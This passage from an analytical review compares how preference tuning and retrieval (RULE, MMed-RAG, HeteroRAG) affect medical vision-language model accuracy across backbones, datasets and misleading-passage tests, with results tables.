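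However, the table doesn't show whether the same kinds of failure became less common in each model. LLaVA-Med's gain on OMVQA-Rad is a net 72 questions, so retrieval may have corrected 72 errors and introduced none, or corrected 172 and introduced 100. The tuned model may also have become better at answering without retrieval. Chen and colleagues report KUD and KID only for Lingshu-7B, and neither RULE nor MMed-RAG reports comparable rates for its additional backbones.

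All these backbones are also medical models from roughly the same generation. Even among such models, the effect of a loss can vary. In the medical comparison of nine DPO versions, some versions performed better than supervised training on one backbone but worse on the other.

### Pairs built from another model's mistakes

Developers could save most of the work of building pairs by reusing one model's pairs to tune another, but this might not work as well. An interference pair comes from a case where a particular model followed a misleading report. Another model might have ignored that report, or might not have known the answer even without it. On a yes/no question, the borrowed pair would still teach the second model the right answer, but it would not target a mistake that this model makes. The balance between rescue and interference pairs could also be wrong for the second model.

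Chen and colleagues built new pairs for each backbone, so they didn't test whether pairs transfer between models. Xia and colleagues don't state whether they built new pairs for LLaVA-Med-1.0 and the three specialist models or reused those from LLaVA-Med-1.5. If they reused them, they have already shown that pairs can transfer.

Chen and colleagues trained HeteroRAG's query writer from Lingshu-7B, then used it unchanged with LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-V. Both models improved, so preference training for the search may carry over even if preference training for the answers doesn't. This is plausible because a good query depends mainly on the question and the collection. Preference pairs for a trained reranker, however, may become less useful as the reranker improves, so Chang and colleagues' method can periodically search for new ones.

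A simple, direct test would be to build one set of preference pairs with LLaVA-Med and another with Lingshu, tune each model on each set, and compare the four results.

### RULE and MMed-RAG on Lingshu-7B

Chen and colleagues also reran RULE and MMed-RAG on Lingshu-7B, alongside two other methods that retrieve reports. MedDr adds retrieved reports when the model answers, without further training. FactMM-RAG uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the reports in the prompt. All four methods searched the same reports with the same retriever.

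| Dataset | No retrieval | MedDr | RULE | MMed-RAG | FactMM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 72.79% | 73.16% | 73.16% | 75.74% | 76.84% |
| SLAKE | 83.65% | 83.65% | 84.38% | 86.06% | 83.89% |
| OMVQA-Rad | 74.92% | 75.08% | 74.67% | 76.33% | 75.58% |
| DME-VQA | 81.92% | 79.71% | 82.61% | 80.70% | 81.92% |
| OMVQA-Oph | 80.83% | 79.50% | 79.50% | 79.08% | 81.50% |
| PathMMU | 57.36% | 61.20% | 65.72% | 68.06% | 73.58% |
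| PathVQA | 77.38% | 77.74% | 81.95% | 85.67% | 91.98% |
| Quilt-VQA | 49.27% | 53.35% | 60.35% | 67.35% | 69.68% |

On Lingshu-7B, RULE changed accuracy on the radiology and eye questions (the first five rows) by between −1.3 and +0.7 points, and MMed-RAG changed it by between −1.8 and +3.0. The same methods had raised accuracy in those fields by 8 to 25 points on LLaVA-Med-1.5. In pathology, the gains on Lingshu-7B remained large.

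On OMVQA-Oph, both methods did worse than the untuned model without retrieval. RULE answered 16 fewer of the 1,200 questions correctly, and MMed-RAG answered 21 fewer. MedDr also answered 16 fewer correctly, so the retrieved reports probably caused most of the drop, and tuning did not reverse it. Differences this small could be chance, but neither method showed the gain it had previously shown on eye images. One reason may be that Lingshu already answered 81% of these questions correctly, so retrieval had few errors to correct and many right answers it could change to wrong ones.

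The comparison with FactMM-RAG raises more doubts about preference tuning. Supervised training beat RULE on six of the eight datasets and MMed-RAG on six. Some of this advantage may come from familiarity with the data, since some training questions came from PathVQA and PathMMU. But supervised training also beat RULE on all three datasets that supplied no training questions (OMVQA-Rad, OMVQA-Oph and Quilt-VQA), and beat MMed-RAG on two of them. Preference tuning on HeteroRAG's own pairs did better than its supervised control, so the value of preference tuning seems to depend heavily on which pairs are used.

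Report writing shows an even larger change. The next table gives BLEU scores on IU-Xray from the MMed-RAG paper and from the rerun.

| Method | LLaVA-Med-1.5 | Lingshu-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 9.64 | 18.50 |
| MedDr | 12.37 | 23.04 |
| RULE | 27.53 | 23.95 |
| MMed-RAG | 31.38 | 24.36 |

RULE and MMed-RAG scored 15 and 19 points higher than MedDr on LLaVA-Med-1.5, but only about one point higher on Lingshu-7B. The differences were probably larger on LLaVA-Med-1.5 because its untuned reports didn't read like a radiologist's. They scored 12.26 on ROUGE-L, while Lingshu's scored 41.00. Training that favors reference reports can teach LLaVA-Med their usual format and wording, which Lingshu already uses. The two experiments used different test samples, so comparisons within each experiment are safer than comparisons between them.

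The reruns come from a competing team, which had more reason to optimize its own method than the older ones. Besides changing the backbone, Chen and colleagues searched a much larger public collection, removed reports whose images overlapped with the test datasets, and used existing question sets and greedy decoding. Any of these changes could explain the smaller gains. Still, a hospital that adopted one of these methods would also change most of these parts of the setup.

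### The outlier, Quilt-VQA

HeteroRAG's largest gain on Lingshu-7B was on Quilt-VQA, where accuracy rose by 23.6 points. The other two backbones gained 2.9 and 4.4 points on the same questions. Chen and colleagues often average over OMVQA-Rad, OMVQA-Oph and Quilt-VQA, and the Quilt-VQA result accounts for 7.9 of the 11.4 points by which HeteroRAG raised Lingshu's average. On the other two datasets, Lingshu's average gain was 5.3 points.

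As noted earlier, Lingshu's starting score was unusually low. Several changes that have nothing to do with using retrieved text raised it substantially.

| Setting | Right answers out of 343 |
|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B, untuned | 169 |
| Lingshu-7B with beam search | 157 |
| Lingshu-7B with DoLa | 229 |
| Lingshu-7B, supervised without retrieval | 219 |
| Lingshu-7B with RULE | 207 |
| Lingshu-7B with MMed-RAG | 231 |
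| Lingshu-7B with HeteroRAG | 250 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B, untuned | 227 |
| HuatuoGPT-V-7B, untuned | 227 |
| Lingshu-32B, untuned | 166 |

DoLa is a decoding method that chooses each token by comparing the scores from a model's later and earlier layers. Without retrieval or any change to the model's weights, it corrected a net 60 answers, compared with 62 for MMed-RAG and 81 for HeteroRAG. But it lowered accuracy on five of the other seven datasets, so it isn't a better decoding method in general.

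Lingshu probably has a problem with the form of these questions. The much larger Lingshu-32B scores just as badly, while two other medical models with 32 to 34 billion parameters each get 234 right. A tendency to give one answer too often would explain this. It would also explain why two pairs of unrelated models have identical scores, if those models mostly give the more common answer. The ties could also be coincidence, and counting each model's "yes" and "no" answers would help show whether they are.

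The same weakness may affect the failure rates. If a model misses a question because of a habit that any change to its prompt or decoding can break, a corrected answer will lower KUD even if the retrieved text was useless. The average KUD and KID for Lingshu-7B include Quilt-VQA, so separate rates for each dataset would help.

### New datasets

Xia and colleagues tested MMed-RAG externally on two parts of PubMedVision, a collection of medical images with text from research articles. On pathology images, AUROC rose from 54.87 to 59.69, alongside the 3.2-point gain in accuracy mentioned earlier. For descriptions of eye photographs, BLEU rose from 17.11 to 22.64 and METEOR from 17.09 to 17.85, but ROUGE-L fell from 20.05 to 14.98.

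Xia and colleagues conclude that the system generalizes well, but the fall in ROUGE-L suggests more caution. On Harvard-FairVLMed, the dataset used for tuning, ROUGE-L had risen from 11.36 to 16.59. The tuned model may have learned to write in the style of that dataset's notes, which would raise ROUGE-L there and lower it on datasets whose reference texts are written differently.

HeteroRAG did better on new data. In the later version of the paper, it gained 9.2 and 3.9 points on the two radiology datasets used in training and 5.5 on a new one. For eye images, it gained 6.6 points on the training dataset and 5.2 on a new one. The similar gains suggest that most of the improvement was not specific to the training datasets.

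The results from rerunning MMed-RAG are less favorable. It gained 4.6 points on OMVQA-Rad in the earlier version of the HeteroRAG paper, which trained on similar questions, but 1.4 points in the later version, which did not.

A new hospital would also change more than the questions, but Chen and colleagues searched the same collections for the familiar and the new datasets. For Quilt-VQA, they removed reports with overlapping images, but both the questions and some of the reports come from teaching material about pathology, so a report might describe a different frame from the same video. Such overlap probably isn't the main reason for HeteroRAG's gain there, since reports alone added only 4.1 points to the tuned model's score.

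Xia and colleagues also ran one test of MMed-RAG's tuning outside medicine. They applied it to LITE, a model that predicts river conditions, after training a retriever to find descriptions of similar conditions. The table shows root mean square error, a measure of the typical size of the error, so lower is better.

| Setting | Water temperature | River flow |
|---|---|---|
| LITE alone | 2.02 | 2.39 |
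| With retrieval | 1.93 | 2.27 |
| With retrieval and preference tuning | 1.74 | 2.11 |

Unlike the medical tests on other backbones, this one measures the effect of tuning separately from that of retrieval. Retrieval reduced the errors by about 5%, and tuning reduced them by a further 10% for temperature and 7% for flow. But LITE takes measurements over time instead of images and outputs numbers. MMed-RAG builds pairs by sorting answers into right and wrong, but Xia and colleagues don't explain how close a forecast must be to count as right. The result suggests that the approach can work in another field, but it provides little evidence about photographs, maps or diagrams.

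### Another retriever, or a different prompt

The choice of retriever can matter as much as the tuning. On IU-Xray, untuned LLaVA-Med-1.5 scored 75.47% without retrieval. With four different retrievers, it scored 84.82%, 79.09%, 75.13% and 72.13%, so two of them made it worse. Xia and colleagues tuned the model only with the best retriever. They did not test the tuned model with the other three, where learning to resist bad reports should help most.

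One experiment did try to make the reports more helpful. A large medical language model wrote explanations of how to reach the right answer from noisy reports, and a smaller model learned from these explanations to filter the reports. Filtering raised accuracy from 84.82% to 85.38% without preference tuning and from 89.54% to 89.91% with it. The benefit of tuning stayed almost the same, but filtering had made the reports only slightly more useful.

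HeteroRAG lost most of its gain on OMVQA-Rad when Chen and colleagues gave it the simpler document search described earlier. With that search, it scored within 0.4 points of K-LLaVA on OMVQA-Rad and OMVQA-Oph, but still 5.0 points higher on Quilt-VQA. K-LLaVA is a supervised method that searches documents in a similar way but uses no reports.

It is unclear whether Chen and colleagues used the simpler search only for the test or also to rebuild the pairs. If they used it only for the test, the result shows that the gains partly depend on the retriever. If they also rebuilt the pairs with it, the result shows that the method works less well with poorer documents.

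In another experiment, they did change the retrieved material after tuning, testing the version of HeteroRAG tuned with retrieved images while black masks covered those images. Average accuracy rose from 78.56% to 79.14%, and the model answered 34 more questions correctly on OMVQA-Rad. The images had therefore still been distracting the model even though it had trained with them, so preference tuning does not automatically teach a model to ignore everything unhelpful in its prompt.

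Tuned models may also depend on prompt format. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered LLaVA-Med-1.5's accuracy on IU-Xray by 8.7 points without MMed-RAG and by 5.4 points with it, though the model was still more accurate with MMed-RAG. Xia and colleagues suggest that the model handles such prompts badly because its original training didn't mix several images with text.

### Deliberately misleading passages

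Retrieved reports may be irrelevant or only slightly misleading. The DPO experiment by Lee and colleagues, described earlier, is a harder test because its 1,834 preference pairs came from NQ-Swap, in which a false answer replaces the true one in a passage. However, it uses pictures of text instead of medical images.

They then tested the model on ConflictQA, whose false passages are written from scratch. When a text and an image supported different wrong answers, the model gave the image's answer 41.11% of the time before DPO and 38.15% afterwards. Even this small improvement may be misleading, because a model that stops following the image can still give the text's wrong answer.

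Supervised training worked better, though it also used a second dataset. It reduced the rate at which the model followed the image from 43.84% to 33.52% in the same kind of test. When the only evidence was a misleading image, the rate fell from 92.89% but remained high at 83.26%. When the only evidence was a reliable image, the rate rose from 80.36% to 83.93%, so the model hadn't just become less likely to follow any image.

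DPO's weak result may have causes other than one-sided pairs. Training made only one pass through the data, and the test used a different kind of false passage from the training. Testing the tuned model on unused NQ-Swap questions would show whether it had learned little or had learned something that didn't transfer.

### Larger and newer models

As of December 2026, no team appears to have published an independent replication of RULE, MMed-RAG or HeteroRAG on a large, current general-purpose model. Other papers can make replication look more common than it is. *Med-VRAgent* (2025) includes RULE and MMed-RAG in its comparison on IU-Xray, but their BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR scores are almost certainly copied from the MMed-RAG paper, because they match to the second decimal place. *Making medical vision-language models think causally across modalities with retrieval-augmented cross-modal reasoning*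 (2026) uses MMed-RAG's questions and the same backbone, LLaVA-Med-1.5.

Outside medicine, *Enhancing Visual Question Answering with Multimodal LLMs via Chain-of-Question Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) combines retrieval with its own version of DPO. It aims to improve how a model analyzes a question and its image, not how the model balances retrieved text against its own answer.

Lee and colleagues tuned only Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but they also measured how newer models respond to contradictory evidence. Readers can use the published differences between images and text to calculate how often each model followed a single ConflictQA passage that contradicted its own answer.

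| Model | Passage as text | Passage as an image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83% | 86% |
| InternVL3-38B | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% | 53% |

Size alone doesn't seem to make the open models more resistant. The proprietary models from OpenAI and Anthropic changed their answers much less often, so they might benefit less from training against interference. But some passages correctly contradicted a false belief, so a low rate of change can also mean that a model ignored useful corrections. Each model also faced a different set of questions.

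Instructions did not reliably substitute for tuning. When the image came first and the text last, GPT-5.4 followed them almost equally, with an image preference of 1.80. Asking it to consider both sources jointly raised this to 71.26, a strong preference for the image.

In medicine, the largest open question about scale is whether HeteroRAG would help Lingshu-32B as much as it helped the 7-billion-parameter model. Without retrieval or preference tuning, Lingshu-32B scored 80.58% on OMVQA-Rad, almost the same as the tuned smaller model with retrieval (80.42%), and it was 1.75 points behind that model on OMVQA-Oph. Chen and colleagues did not apply HeteroRAG to the larger model, so their results don't show whether it would gain another five points or whether it already contains much of the information that retrieval supplied to the smaller one.
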